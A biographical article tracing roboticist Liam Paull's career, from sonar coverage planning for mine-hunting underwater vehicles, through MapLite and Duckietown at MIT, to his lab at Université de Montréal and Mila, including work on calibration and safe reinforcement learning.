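# Liam Paull: a career from underwater robots to a professorship at Université de Montréal and Mila

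## Doctoral work on underwater vehicles at the University of New Brunswick

Liam Paull is a roboticist and associate professor at Université de Montréal. Mila's profile *Liam Paull* also lists him as a core academic member of Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair (a long-term research award under Canada's national AI strategy), and co-lead of the Montréal Robotics and Embodied AI Lab (REAL). He completed his doctorate in 2013 at the University of New Brunswick (UNB) in Fredericton. It dealt with how a small robotic submarine should search the seabed for mines, a fairly narrow military problem.

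### From McGill to Fredericton

Paull describes his path to the PhD on the University of New Brunswick's page *Liam Paull*, written while he was still a student there. He received a B.Eng. in computer engineering from McGill University in December 2004, took a few years off to work and travel, and registered at UNB in 2007. He switched from a master's degree to the PhD after one year. A news item on the same page calls the McGill degree a Bachelor of Science, but his own entry is more specific.

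Paull's first projects at UNB were on energy systems. He modelled a domestic electric water heater for a demand-side management programme, in which a utility tries to shift or reduce household consumption, and worked on control systems for the inverters in renewable energy systems. His supervisor, Howard Li, lists both the water heater and autonomous underwater vehicles among the research topics on his website, so Paull probably just changed projects within Li's group. Paull described himself at the time as "more of an algorithm and higher level theory guy", which fits the work he did next.

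The university's pages differ on who supervised Paull. The lab page names only Li, while the library's record for the thesis, Paull (2013), *Robust online adaptive sensor-driven survey planning for single and multiple autonomous underwater vehicles*, lists Li, Mae Seto and Liuchen Chang as advisors. The library record is the formal one, and there is no reason to doubt it. Seto's role matters because she worked at Defence R&D Canada, the Canadian defence department's research agency, in Dartmouth, Nova Scotia.

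The problem came from the agency, which wanted a planner that would give a uniform probability of detecting a mine over an entire area, as Li (2009) explained in *Coverage Mission Planner for Mine Countermeasure*. NATO's standard planning methods assumed a forward-looking sonar on the hull of a ship and had turned out to be unusable for underwater vehicles, whose sonars look sideways. Operators had little more than some rules of thumb.

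Paull belonged to COBRA (Collaboration Based Robotics and Automation), a UNB group that had worked on air and ground robots since 2009. According to COBRA's *Projects* page, its partners at the agency's Atlantic centre had a fleet of Iver2 submersibles with sonar, cameras, a Doppler log for measuring speed and an acoustic modem. Paull was the group's contact for the underwater project. He told the university that before starting he hadn't realized how big an issue underwater mines are. He gave the example of a navy ship about to enter a harbour in Iraq, where one of these vehicles, or a team of them, could go in first and scan the bottom.

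### Why a submerged vehicle loses its position

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed submersible that carries out a mission without a human steering it. To do this, it needs an estimate of its pose, meaning its position and orientation. GPS supplies the position at the surface, but sea water absorbs radio signals within a very short distance, so the vehicle gets its last GPS fix just before it dives.

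After that the vehicle falls back on dead reckoning, which estimates its position by adding up its measured motion. A Doppler log measures speed over the bottom, a compass measures heading and inertial sensors measure acceleration. Each measurement is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate. For example, a one-degree compass error puts the estimated position about 17 metres to the side of the true one after a kilometre of straight travel, and dead reckoning alone can't detect the mistake.

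Several remedies exist, but each has a drawback. The vehicle can surface for a new fix, which interrupts the survey. Someone can lay acoustic beacons on the seabed, which is awkward in a harbour that may be mined. Or the vehicle can use simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), building a map of an unknown place while working out its own position in it. When it recognizes a feature it has already mapped, it can correct its accumulated drift, but SLAM needs recognizable features, and a flat muddy bottom has few. Paull surveyed the methods with Sajad Saeedi, Seto and Li in "AUV Navigation and Localization: A Review", published in the *IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering* in January 2014. Saeedi was COBRA's contact for SLAM, and Paull was its contact for the submersibles.

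The doctorate was about survey planning, as the title of the thesis indicates, although the review can suggest it was about navigation. Navigation mattered because a plan is of little use if the vehicle drifts away from it. A book chapter from those years, Paull, Saeedi and Li's *Path planning for autonomous underwater vehicles* (2012), in a volume on marine robots that Seto edited, has the same emphasis. It starts from the point where the vehicle already has a map and a position.

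### Planning while the survey runs

Coverage planning means choosing a path so that a sensor inspects every part of an area well enough. For decades the usual method has been to follow evenly spaced parallel tracks, as in mowing a lawn, with the route fixed in advance. A sidescan sonar sends pings at right angles to the direction of travel and times the echoes. Software assembles the echoes into a picture of the seabed, and an analyst or a program later searches it for objects that resemble mines.

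Paull found three problems with setting the tracks beforehand. Currents and other disturbances may keep the vehicle from following them exactly. The quality of the sonar image depends on conditions that nobody knows in advance, so a careful operator assumes the worst and spaces the tracks too closely. The position estimate also drifts once the vehicle dives, so a vehicle that seems to be on its track may be somewhere else. The thesis deals with the sonar problem first.

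Paull's method starts with a curve that gives, for each sideways distance from the vehicle, the confidence that the sonar will correctly detect a mine there. The curve depends heavily on the seabed type, and Paull's lecture slides *The More you Know*, from about 2010, show separate curves for sand, clay and cobble, out to 70 metres. Paull divided the search area into cells, and the planner updated a confidence value for each cell during the survey. If the vehicle meets cobble where the operator had expected sand, the values come out lower, and the planner can send the vehicle back or move the next track closer.

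To decide where to go next, the planner needs a measure of how much there is still to learn about a cell. Paull used entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a cell with confidence $P$ it is

$$H = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

At $P=0.5$ the sonar is no better than chance and the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits at $P=0.9$ and about 0.08 at $P=0.99$. A second look at the same cell helps more if it comes from a different angle. In the slides, two looks from the same direction count as one, two looks at right angles count as independent, and looks at angles in between count proportionally. If each look has a confidence of 0.8, a second look from the same side leaves the confidence for that cell at 0.8, while one at right angles raises it to 0.96.

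A planner that always heads for the neighbouring cell with the most to learn is greedy, and greedy planners get into trouble. They leave small unfinished patches behind and have to come back for them, or they end up in a finished region with no reason to prefer any direction. Looking several moves ahead would help, at a computing cost that a small vehicle may not be able to afford. Paull's way round this was a quantity he called branch entropy. The planner draws a graph of the cells it could reach from its present position, splits it into branches by the first move, and scores each branch $k$ by

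$$G_k=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L}(L-l+1)\,\bar H_{lk}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l},$$

where $L$ is the number of steps the graph extends and $\bar H_{lk}$ is the average entropy of the cells $l$ steps away on that branch. It is just a weighted average in which near cells count for more.

In a made-up example with three steps, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. One branch has average entropies of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The greedy planner compares only the first step and takes the first branch, because 0.5 is higher than 0.2. Branch entropy, the weighted average over all three steps, is 0.30 for the first branch and 0.55 for the second. The vehicle therefore takes the second branch, towards the large unexplored patch one step further on. The full planner also rewards immediate information and penalizes turning and distance.

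The slides also include a preliminary comparison in which the greedy method needed a path of 1,080 metres and branch entropy needed 790, about 27 percent shorter. Because this was a single comparison against Paull's own simpler method, it is weak evidence of how the planner would do against a competent lawn-mower pattern. In the journal version, *Sensor-Driven Online Coverage Planning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Paull, Saeedi and colleagues (2013) report more broadly that the method produces shorter paths than conventional means, and describe it as the first known method to plan a mine survey online from sensor data. By then the cells were hexagons, which are convenient because all six neighbours of a cell are the same distance away.

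The early version's rule for ending a mission looks weak for mine hunting. In the slides, the mission is complete when the average confidence over all cells passes a threshold, but an average doesn't show whether or where some areas have low confidence. If nine tenths of the seabed is at 0.97 and the last tenth is at 0.55, the average is still about 0.93. Li had described the goal as a *uniform* probability of detection, which is stricter.

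### Coverage when the position is uncertain

All of this depends on the planner marking the right cells as inspected. If the vehicle is 15 metres from its estimated position, the planner marks one strip of seabed while the sonar inspects another. The coverage map then looks complete even though it has a gap. In mine clearance this is about the worst kind of error, because somebody will rely on the map and sail over the gap.

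Paull addressed this in the second part of the thesis by carrying the uncertainty through to the coverage map. *Cooperative Area Coverage* (Paull, Seto and Leonard, 2015), a short paper from his later period at MIT, summarizes the procedure. For each cell within reach of the sonar, the software uses the uncertainty in the pose to calculate a spread of possible sideways distances. It then uses the sonar curve to convert that spread into a spread of possible confidence values. Finally, it combines the result with earlier passes over the same cell, in effect keeping the best look so far.

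Suppose, with invented figures, that a cell is probably 30 metres to the side but could be anywhere from 20 to 40, and that the sonar's confidence is 0.95 at 20 metres, 0.90 at 30 and 0.70 at 40. The older method would record only 0.90. The probabilistic one records that the confidence may be as low as 0.70, which is a reason to survey the cell again if 0.70 isn't good enough. The rule for combining passes is also more cautious than the one in the slides, where a second look from another angle could raise the confidence above that of either look alone.

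A filter estimates only the vehicle's current pose, while a smoother uses new information to re-estimate the whole path travelled. A filter is usually enough for steering, which depends on where the vehicle is now. Smoothing becomes important for coverage, because coverage depends on everywhere the sonar has been.

If a vehicle drifts steadily east during an hour's dive, GPS might show when it surfaces that its estimated position is 20 metres off. A filter corrects only the present position, leaving an hour of wrong entries in the coverage map. A smoother also corrects the earlier path, by perhaps 10 metres at the half-hour mark and almost nothing near the start, so the software can redraw the map. The new map can show a strip that the vehicle missed forty minutes earlier, while there is still time to go back for it. Smoothing can also reduce uncertainty about the earlier path enough to show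 that a doubtful strip was well covered.

With this in place, Paull claimed that the method could guarantee coverage in the field as well as on the plan. Paull, Seto and Li (2014), in *Area coverage planning that accounts for pose uncertainty with an AUV seabed surveying application*, repeat the claim for severe drift. The method is probabilistic, however, and its guarantee depends on a condition that the later, full journal paper makes clearer. Paull, Seto and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic cooperative mobile robot area coverage and its application to autonomous seabed mapping*, show that coverage is guaranteed as long as the pose estimates are consistent, which means roughly that the estimated error must match the real one. The real error may be large, but the guarantee fails if the model leaves out a source of error, such as a compass bias, because the software then calculates a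 small uncertainty around the wrong place.

### Several vehicles on a poor channel

The third part of the thesis extends the method to teams. Two vehicles can split an area between them, and they can help each other navigate if they can measure how far apart they are.

The vehicles measure the distances between them with sound. If their clocks are precisely synchronized and a message includes the time it was sent, the receiver can work out how long it took to arrive. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, so a delay of 0.2 seconds means that the sender was about 300 metres away. A clock error of one millisecond shifts the distance by 1.5 metres, and an error of a tenth of a second would make the measurement useless. The advantage of this method is that every vehicle that receives a broadcast can calculate its distance to the sender without having to reply.

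A distance measurement reduces uncertainty about the receiver's position along the line to the sender but not across it, so the vehicles need a series of exchanges from different directions. With a smoother, each exchange also improves the estimate of the past path, and therefore the coverage map.

Paull and colleagues put the capacity of the vehicles' communication channel at roughly 10 to 100 bytes per second, with 20 to 50 percent of messages lost, and the vehicles have to take turns using it. At such rates, message size determines whether a scheme works at all. In Paull's algorithm, the data in each broadcast grows linearly with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle added 20 bytes, for example, a team of three would need 60 bytes per message and a team of six would need 120, which would take 1.2 seconds to send at 100 bytes per second and 12 seconds at 10. If the size instead grew with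 the square of the number of vehicles, starting from the same 60 bytes for three, six vehicles would need 240 bytes per message. A single message would then take 24 seconds at the slower rate, and all the vehicles would be drifting during that time.

Up to half of all messages also fail to get through, so Paull designed the algorithm to avoid a backlog of unsent data. If the vehicles saved lost data to send later, their messages would grow longer, on a channel that already fails to carry short ones. At MIT, Paull returned to the question of how much a team gains from cooperating. In one simulation of two vehicles there, cooperation shortened each path by about 17 percent.

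### On the water near Halifax

Paull tested the algorithms in simulation and on an Iver2. For the simulations, the COBRA group paired a planner written in Matlab with MOOS-IvP, a software system for marine robots from Oxford and MIT that the US Navy also used. The planner kept the detection probabilities for the whole area and issued new waypoints on request. Defence R&D Canada ran its vehicles on different software, called MIRO, and one of Paull's jobs was to make it work with MOOS-IvP. Between the simulations and the trials in the water, the team ran the planner with real hardware in a simulated mission.

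The team did the fieldwork from a barge near Halifax in September. The year was probably 2011, since the University of New Brunswick article describing the work says Paull expected to finish in the fall of 2012, though his thesis is dated 2013. The team first ran the algorithms with the vehicle in view on the surface, then let it dive. It came back up, but Paull found the wait nerve-wracking. "You sit there and twiddle your thumbs and hope it comes back up," he said.

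The methods were effective in trials on the Iver2, according to published accounts, and the 2014 paper reports in-water experiments for the version that handles pose uncertainty. These results are reasonable evidence that the planner can run on a real vehicle at sea, but weaker evidence of how many mines a survey would miss, which is what the navy cared about. The planner uses the sonar's detection curve as an input, and a trial of the planner doesn't test whether that curve is accurate.

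More than a decade after the Halifax trials, Goh, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *AUV Waypoint Re-planning for Optimal Sonar Area Coverage*, still called the fixed-track "mow-the-lawn" survey ubiquitous. They presented their method for replanning tracks during the mission as preliminary and tested it in simulation. In mid-2014, when the pose-uncertainty paper went to a robotics conference in Hong Kong, Paull's address on it was the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT.

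## Underwater mapping, self-driving cars and Duckietown at MIT

At MIT, Paull was first a postdoc in John Leonard's Marine Robotics Group, where he worked on SLAM for underwater robots, and then a research scientist in Daniela Rus's Distributed Robotics Lab, where he led a self-driving car project funded by Toyota. His homepage lists the posts in that order but without dates. The postdoc began between his doctorate in 2013 and mid-2014, when his papers already listed an MIT address. In April 2016, the MIT News article *Self-driving cars, meet rubber duckies* still described him as a postdoc, although he was by then also working on the Toyota project. By the fall of 2017 he was teaching in Montréal, according to Duckietown, the robotics education project he helped to start, so the second post probably lasted no more than about a year and a half.

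### What a team of submersibles has to send

The third part of Paull's thesis dealt with submersibles that use sound to measure their distance from one another. In *Decentralized Cooperative Trajectory Estimation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Paull, Seto and Leonard (2014) worked out in detail what a team of these vehicles must transmit so that each can re-estimate its whole path, which the coverage method in the thesis requires. Defence R&D Canada, where Seto still worked, helped pay for the research.

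Each vehicle measures its depth with a pressure sensor, in addition to taking the usual Doppler log, compass and GPS readings. It needs the depths of both vehicles because the distance it calculates from a message's travel time is the straight-line distance between them, which includes any difference in depth. If two vehicles are 100 metres apart in a straight line and 60 metres apart in depth, they are 80 metres apart on the map.

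If every vehicle sent all its raw data to all the others, the channel would be too slow to carry it. Paull and colleagues calculated that three vehicles, each taking 30 one-byte readings per second and transmitting in ten-second turns, would need 21,600 bits, or 2,700 bytes, per turn. The channel carries at best about 1,000 bytes in that time. Cutting each reading to a single bit reduces the total to 2,700 bits. They call that unachievable as well, which seems a bit strong, since about 34 bytes per second is within the range they give for the channel. Lost messages are a more serious obstacle because, in the worst case, each vehicle would have to send its sensor data again from the start of the mission.

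Their way out was to have each vehicle treat the others as moving beacons. To use a distance measurement, a vehicle needs to know where the sender was at that moment. It doesn't need the sender's heading, or the details of its route since the last exchange. The sender can therefore add up all its small movements into one displacement with one uncertainty:

$$\Delta x_{t_1\to t_2}=\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2}\Delta x_t,\qquad \Sigma_{t_1\to t_2}=\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2}\Sigma_t,$$

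where $\Delta x_t$ is the movement in one time step, by dead reckoning, and $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of its error, which describes how large the error is likely to be and in which direction. Ten minutes of movement take up the same number of bytes as ten seconds, though the uncertainty is larger.

For each other vehicle, a message contains up to two of these displacements, the last distance measured to it, the depth that goes with that distance, and one bit to acknowledge its last message. If the sender has a recent GPS fix, it adds the fix and its movement since then. Not counting the displacement attached to the GPS fix, a message contains at most four displacements in a team of three and at most ten in a team of six. The vehicles transmit in a fixed order, so a message doesn't have to identify its sender.

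A sender has to wait for the acknowledgement bit in the other vehicle's next transmission to know whether its message arrived. Each vehicle therefore keeps a list of contact points, the times of the last confirmed exchange in each direction with every other vehicle, and sends its displacement since those times. If a message fails, the contact point doesn't change and the next displacement covers a longer period, so the algorithm avoids a backlog.

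If a message arrives but its acknowledgement doesn't, the sender treats the message as lost and measures from the older contact point, so the receiver can end up with two overlapping displacements. Suppose one is 300 metres since minute 0 and the other is 120 metres since minute 6, both in a straight line. Using both as separate evidence would count the last 120 metres twice and understate the uncertainty of the result. Instead, the receiver subtracts one from the other, recording 180 metres for the first six minutes and 120 metres for the rest. This works because the displacements are plain sums. Each vehicle then solves a least-squares problem to find the set of positions that best fits all its measurements.

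For the test, the team used navigation data they had collected with an Iver2 in Nova Scotia in October 2012, before Paull finished his doctorate. They played several runs back at the same time, as separate vehicles, and simulated the distances and messages between them, so they could choose how many messages were lost. With 80 percent of messages lost, uncertainty about position still grew clearly more slowly than with no communication. With half of them lost, the re-estimated paths were nearly as certain as with a perfect channel. In a two-vehicle run, one vehicle surfaced twice for GPS, and the other got most of the benefit without surfacing.

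These results are encouraging, but they all show the algorithm's own estimate of its uncertainty, not the distance between the estimated track and the true one. The team also simulated the distance measurements, so their errors presumably matched the algorithm's assumptions better than real ones would. Paull's guarantee of coverage depends on the calculated uncertainty being right, and these tests provide little evidence that it is. The team left a large deployment with several real vehicles to future work.

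Paull worked on related problems for the rest of his postdoc. His MIT project page lists a method for submersibles to build a shared map over a channel that can't carry all the features they find, and trials of cooperative coverage with another MIT group's autonomous kayaks. With Leonard and Guoquan Huang, he then generalized the mapping approach to robots with limited memory or computing power. He also worked with Beipeng Mu and Ross Finman on maps made of objects, a subject he returned to in Montréal. In 2014 he helped lead the student team that won RobotX, a competition for autonomous boats in Singapore.

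### Driving without a detailed map

The Toyota project began in January 2016. According to Paull's project page, its aim was a car that a human drives but that is "incapable of crashing". The Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center, which Rus led at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), had the same aim, and MIT News put the whole collaboration at $25 million. Leonard also took part, and he, Rus and Paull wrote a paper on the project's test vehicles with ten others, including Felix Naser, the first author.

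The best-documented work that Paull co-wrote for the project addresses a narrower problem. Most self-driving cars find their position by comparing sensor readings with a detailed map recorded and corrected beforehand. According to *MapLite* (Ort, Murthy and colleagues, 2019), such a map takes about 200 gigabytes for the 20,000 miles of road in a small city, and roadworks or even seasonal vegetation can make it obsolete within months. The United States has over four million miles of road, and companies have little reason to map the quiet ones, so cars that rely on these maps can't drive there.

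Teddy Ort, a graduate student of Rus's, developed an alternative with her and Paull. The MIT News article *Self-driving cars for country roads* described the first version in May 2018, when Paull was already an assistant professor in Montréal. A Toyota Prius with a laser scanner (lidar) and motion sensors drove itself on unpaved roads in Devens, Massachusetts, and detected the road more than 100 feet ahead. A human driver had to take over at intersections, an important limit that Ort and colleagues state in the later paper but that the article doesn't mention.

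The second version removed that limit. It came out online in December 2019 and in the April 2020 issue of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, well after Paull had left MIT. Four of its eight authors, including Ort and Rus, were at MIT. The other four, Paull, Krishna Murthy, Sai Krishna Gottipati and Dhaivat Bhatt, were in Montréal. The Toyota Research Institute still paid for the work.

The system starts with a destination and a free, volunteer-maintained map from OpenStreetMap. The map is only a network of points joined by road segments, and its positions can be off by several metres. The car also has lidar, and it measures its own motion from its wheels and inertial sensors. It uses GPS once, for a starting position, then relies on dead reckoning with corrections, much like a submersible. In one 80-second stretch, dead reckoning alone put the map off by more than five metres.

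To correct the drift, the software first labels each lidar point as road or not road. It uses the point's height, the roughness of the surface around it and the strength of the reflection, along with two features that describe the scanner itself. A neural network did this slightly better in tests, but the team chose a simpler classifier because it was much faster. The software then shifts and turns the map until its roads lie where the lidar finds road. For a point at distance $d$ from the nearest road line on the map, the model gives the probability of a "road" label as

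$$P(\text{road})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d-r_w}},$$

where $r_w$ is a setting that reflects the width of the road. If $r_w$ is 3 metres, for example, the probability is about 0.95 on the line, 0.5 at 3 metres and 0.05 at 6 metres. The best position of the map is the one that makes the labels most probable overall, without straying too far from the car's measured motion. With some shortcuts this takes 20 milliseconds instead of ten seconds. It reduced the error in the map's position by about 86 percent on average.

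A standard search algorithm finds the shortest route through the network. At an intersection, the route gives only a rough path, such as a right turn. The car can't follow this path exactly, because the free map might place the side road in the trees. Instead, the planner finds the spot within the lidar's range that is on actual road and closest to where the rough path leads. It then fits a smooth curve to that spot, trading off distance from the road's centre, length and sharpness of the bends.

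In the main road test, the car drove 16.1 kilometres to randomly chosen destinations and crossed 107 intersections without the safety driver having to intervene. The team also compared it with an expert human driver on a separate 1.2-kilometre route with ten intersections. The root-mean-square deviation from a reference drive was 49 centimetres for the car and 43 for the human. The car was more repeatable, as its two runs differed by 17 centimetres and the human's by 31.

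The team also tested the system with parts switched off. Without the local planner, the safety driver had to step in 1.3 times per kilometre. Without the map correction, there were no interventions, but the car drove less accurately. Without either, the team abandoned the test after ten interventions. So the local planner mattered more than the map correction for keeping the car on the road, and the map could be fairly inaccurate as long as it showed correctly how the roads connected.

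This is good evidence that the idea works on roads of this kind, but much weaker evidence of safety. Even if the 107 intersections were independent trials, a run without failures is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent, or about one intersection in 36. The roads were also mostly single-lane, and the planner steered down the middle, which wouldn't work with oncoming traffic. Ort and colleagues say they could add lane boundaries to the planner. They tested a multi-lane traffic circle only in simulation. When Ort completed his doctorate under Rus with *Autonomous Navigation without HD Prior Maps* (2022), most self-driving systems in the field still relied on detailed maps.

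### A small robot and a model town

In the spring of 2016, Paull and Andrea Censi, a research scientist in another MIT laboratory, led a graduate course in which every student got a small self-driving car. The course was called Duckietown, after the rubber ducks that serve as passengers and pedestrians in its model town. Leonard, Rus and Jonathan How oversaw it. Paull also used the cars to test algorithms for the Toyota project.

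The robot, called a Duckiebot, has two motors, a battery, a Raspberry Pi 2 (a cheap single-board computer) and one camera with a fish-eye lens. *Duckietown*, a 2017 paper by Paull, Tani and 28 colleagues, puts the cost at about $150 per vehicle and $2 per square metre of town. Most robots in that price range used infrared or distance sensors. The designers chose a camera because it makes the robot more like a real car and harder to program.

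The town consists of interlocking foam tiles with white, yellow and red tape for the lane markings. To stay in its lane, the robot corrects the camera image for the lighting, picks out short line segments in the right colours and projects them onto the ground. Each segment amounts to a vote for a particular position in the lane. A white segment, for example, should lie on the right-hand edge, so its distance from the robot implies how far the robot is from the centre. False detections scatter their votes while the real markings agree with one another, so the robot can tolerate many mistakes. It then steers by

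$$u=k_d\,d+k_\varphi\,\varphi,$$

where $d$ is its sideways distance from the centre of the lane, $\varphi$ is its angle to the lane, and the two constants set how strongly it reacts to each. In good light it drove for more than 30 minutes on average before failing and stayed within 15 centimetres of the centre.

Harder tasks build on this one. The robot uses signs with printed codes to plan a route and to work out where it is in the town, to within about 10 centimetres when it can see three signs. The navigation software in the 2017 paper starts from an accurate map of the tiles, so MIT News's report that the robots would drive with no pre-programmed maps is true of lane following but not of navigation. At junctions with stop signs, the robots coordinate by blinking coloured lights at different frequencies. If two robots facing each other claim the junction at the same moment, each waits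 for a random time and tries again.

The small computer can't run all of this at once, so the software switches on only the parts needed for the current task. Paull had worked on similar limits in underwater robotics, and the 2017 paper lists his research on mapping with scarce resources among the platform's uses.

*Duckietown: an Innovative Way to Teach Autonomy*, by Tani, Paull and colleagues, describes the course. It advertised 12 places, drew 67 applicants and accepted 27, one of whom dropped out. The 34 staff outnumbered the students. The students assembled their robots, got them to drive round a loop, and then worked in teams of two to five. In the first round the teams wrote basic functions, such as detecting other vehicles. In the second they combined these into behaviour such as taking turns at a junction. The course had no exam and ended with a public demonstration at MIT's open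 house, with eight model towns and over two thousand visitors.

Duckietown later reported 24 students and over 3,000 visitors for the same course, but Tani and colleagues wrote within months of the event, so their figures are probably more reliable. Their evidence that the teaching worked is fairly weak. Most students were happy with the course, but they were most critical when asked how much it had helped them learn, which Tani and colleagues attribute to the time spent building everything from scratch. Two high school students reproduced the robots' behaviour from the written instructions with little supervision, which is a better sign for the platform.

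### From one course to a foundation

Many of the organizers left MIT after the first course, but they had released the designs, software and teaching materials for free, and universities in Taiwan, China and the United States soon adopted them. In the fall of 2017 Paull taught a joint edition of the course from Montréal with Censi and Jacopo Tani at ETH Zurich, Matthew Walter in Chicago and Hsueh-Cheng Wang in Taiwan. Students worked in groups that spanned continents. In IEEE Spectrum's *Learn to Program Self-Driving Cars (and Help Duckies Commute) With Duckietown*, Censi said that requests from learners and institutions all over the world had persuaded the team to expand.

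A crowdfunding campaign in 2018 made the hardware easier to buy. That December, the Duckietown Foundation, a non-profit registered in Massachusetts, held a driving competition with real robots at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Montréal. Paull is the foundation's co-founder and director, according to his Mila profile, and Censi was its president at the time of the IEEE Spectrum interview.

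The online course, *Self-Driving Cars with Duckietown*, opened on edX in 2021. ETH Zurich led its development, with Université de Montréal and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago as partners, and Paull was one of the instructors. Duckietown counted over 7,000 learners from more than 170 countries in the first group. When it announced a second, self-paced edition, Duckietown (2022) reported a total of over 7,200 learners and said that more than 175 universities used its platform. These are the project's own figures, and probably far fewer people finished the course, as is usual for free online courses. Since 2025, learners have also been able to use a simulated robot.

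*Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (2024), a survey of the field, provides some outside evidence that Duckietown influenced research. It dates a significant increase in papers to around 2016, when Duckietown and two other platforms, BARC and AutoRally, appeared, but it doesn't separate Duckietown's share of the increase from theirs. The original team of more than 25 has since shrunk to three founders, according to Maker Faire Rome (2025). Tani is chief executive, Censi does research at ETH Zurich, and Paull is chief technology officer alongside his professorship in Montréal.

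## Professor at Université de Montréal and Mila

Paull moved to Université de Montréal in 2017. His official profiles don't date the move, so the best evidence for the year is the Duckietown course he taught from there that fall. Riseupp's *Expert in Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a page on an online course listing site, also places him at MIT until 2017, but it is a weak source and still gives his old title of assistant professor.

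He is now an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research. He was promoted between May 2018, when he was still an assistant professor, and 2025, when CIFAR's profile gave his new rank. Mila's French profile lists him as "professeur agrégé" (associate professor) in the heading but "professeur adjoint" (assistant professor) in the text below, most likely because someone updated only the heading.

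### Mila and the Canada CIFAR AI Chair

Mila is a research institute that brings together AI researchers from several Québec universities. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at Université de Montréal, founded it, according to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024). Its scientific director in 2026 is Hugo Larochelle, also a professor at the university. The institute is large by academic standards, and Mila (2026) counted over 90 papers by its researchers at that year's NeurIPS conference.

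Mila's affiliated professors hold their posts at the universities, so Paull's core academic membership is in addition to his university job. Every Mila student has one of these professors as a supervisor. Mila also has associate members, whose ties to the institute are presumably looser.

The federal government set up the chairs programme in 2017 as part of its national AI strategy, and CIFAR runs it with Mila and the two other national institutes, Amii in Edmonton and Vector in Toronto. Each chair comes with five years of funding for research and training students (Brooks, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*). CIFAR appointed Paull in 2019 and announced his renewal in October 2025. His CIFAR profile also lists him as a member of the strategy's National Program Committee.

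CIFAR doesn't give the value of Paull's chair, but a later round allows a rough estimate. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the $24M paid for 42 new and renewed chairs, bringing the total to 143. If all 42 run for five years and share the money equally, each gets about $114,000 a year. That would pay for a few graduate students but leave little for robot hardware.

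Paull told CIFAR that he values the money being unrestricted, because it lets him and his students follow their curiosity and do what he called "slow science". He said his own field had "arguably over-promised and under-delivered", since many tasks that look simple have proved hard for machines to do reliably in the physical world. But he was very optimistic about the next few years. He thought generative models might give robots more general knowledge of the world, and that larger collections of robot data and video would help too.

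### The Robotics and Embodied AI Lab

Paull leads the Robotics and Embodied AI Lab (REAL) with Glen Berseth, who came to Montréal from a postdoc at Berkeley and works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Berseth also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The lab is part of Paull's department and is affiliated with Mila. Its stated aim is to make generalist robots and other embodied agents. A generalist robot can handle many tasks in many places, unlike the single-purpose mine-hunting submersible Paull worked on for his doctorate.

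Mila's profile of Paull lists three themes for his lab: representing the world, modelling uncertainty and finding better ways to teach robots new tasks. The first continues his work on SLAM.

The second also goes back to his doctorate. His guarantee of seabed coverage held only if the vehicle's estimated error matched its real error, and neural networks often don't meet this condition because they are overconfident. One of the lab's projects, f-Cal, adds a term to a network's training that penalizes the mismatch. When a well-calibrated network gives a range with 90 percent confidence, the true value should fall inside it about 90 percent of the time.

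For *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Paull and his co-authors built Gigapixel, a simulator in which driving software learns from camera-like images by sharing the road with copies of itself. The simulator draws the world as simple boxes, which lets it run 50,000 steps a second. After some adaptation to real sensor data, the software did about as well as other leading systems on two driving benchmarks, without learning from any human driving.

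### Two awards

In 2023 Paull won the Outstanding Early Career Computer Science Researcher Award from CS-Can/Info-Can, the organization that represents computer science in Canada. According to CS-Can/Info-Can's *Past Winners*, the award goes to faculty members at Canadian universities for excellence in research within ten years of their doctorate. Paull received his in 2013. Colleagues nominate candidates, and a panel of computer scientists from across the country chooses the winners.

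The other award, from 2020, was for MapLite, the system that let a car drive with only a rough free map. *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* honours up to five papers a year, and its editors judge them only on scientific and technological excellence, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters Best Paper Award* page. The prize is $1,000 per paper, or $125 for each of MapLite's eight authors. CIFAR lists the award under Paull's name without naming the paper, but MapLite is the only one credited to him in the society's list and in the IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2020). The award recognizes the MIT project at least as much as anything he started in Montréal.

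### Caution while learning

In his recent research, Paull treats safety as an engineering problem, studying how to limit accidents while a robot learns and how to check its plans before it carries them out. He does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk or governance, whether in an interview, a talk or a signed letter.

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, a paper Paull co-wrote, take up the first problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. To make it avoid accidents, researchers give each accident a cost $c$ and set a limit $\beta$ on the total. A common approach is to maximize

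$$J_r-\lambda\,(J_c-\beta),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ is the expected cost and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. This says what the final policy should look like. On a real robot, though, the accidents on the way there matter too, and early in training the agent has little data about which actions are dangerous.

The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. An ordinary method calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ would improve the score fastest, and takes a step that way. SHAPO first looks for a small change that would make the score *worse*. It calculates the gradient at that worse point, returns to the original parameters and takes its step from there, in the new direction:

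$$\epsilon=\arg\min_{\frac12 e^{T}Fe\,\le\,\delta} g^{T}e,\qquad \tilde g=\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Here $g$ is the ordinary gradient, $L$ is the estimated improvement and $\tilde g$ is the gradient SHAPO uses. The matrix $F$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the agent's behaviour, and $\delta$ limits how much the behaviour can change. The reasoning is that when data are scarce, the agent can't distinguish its policy from slightly different ones, so it should improve the policy as if one of the worse ones were the true one.

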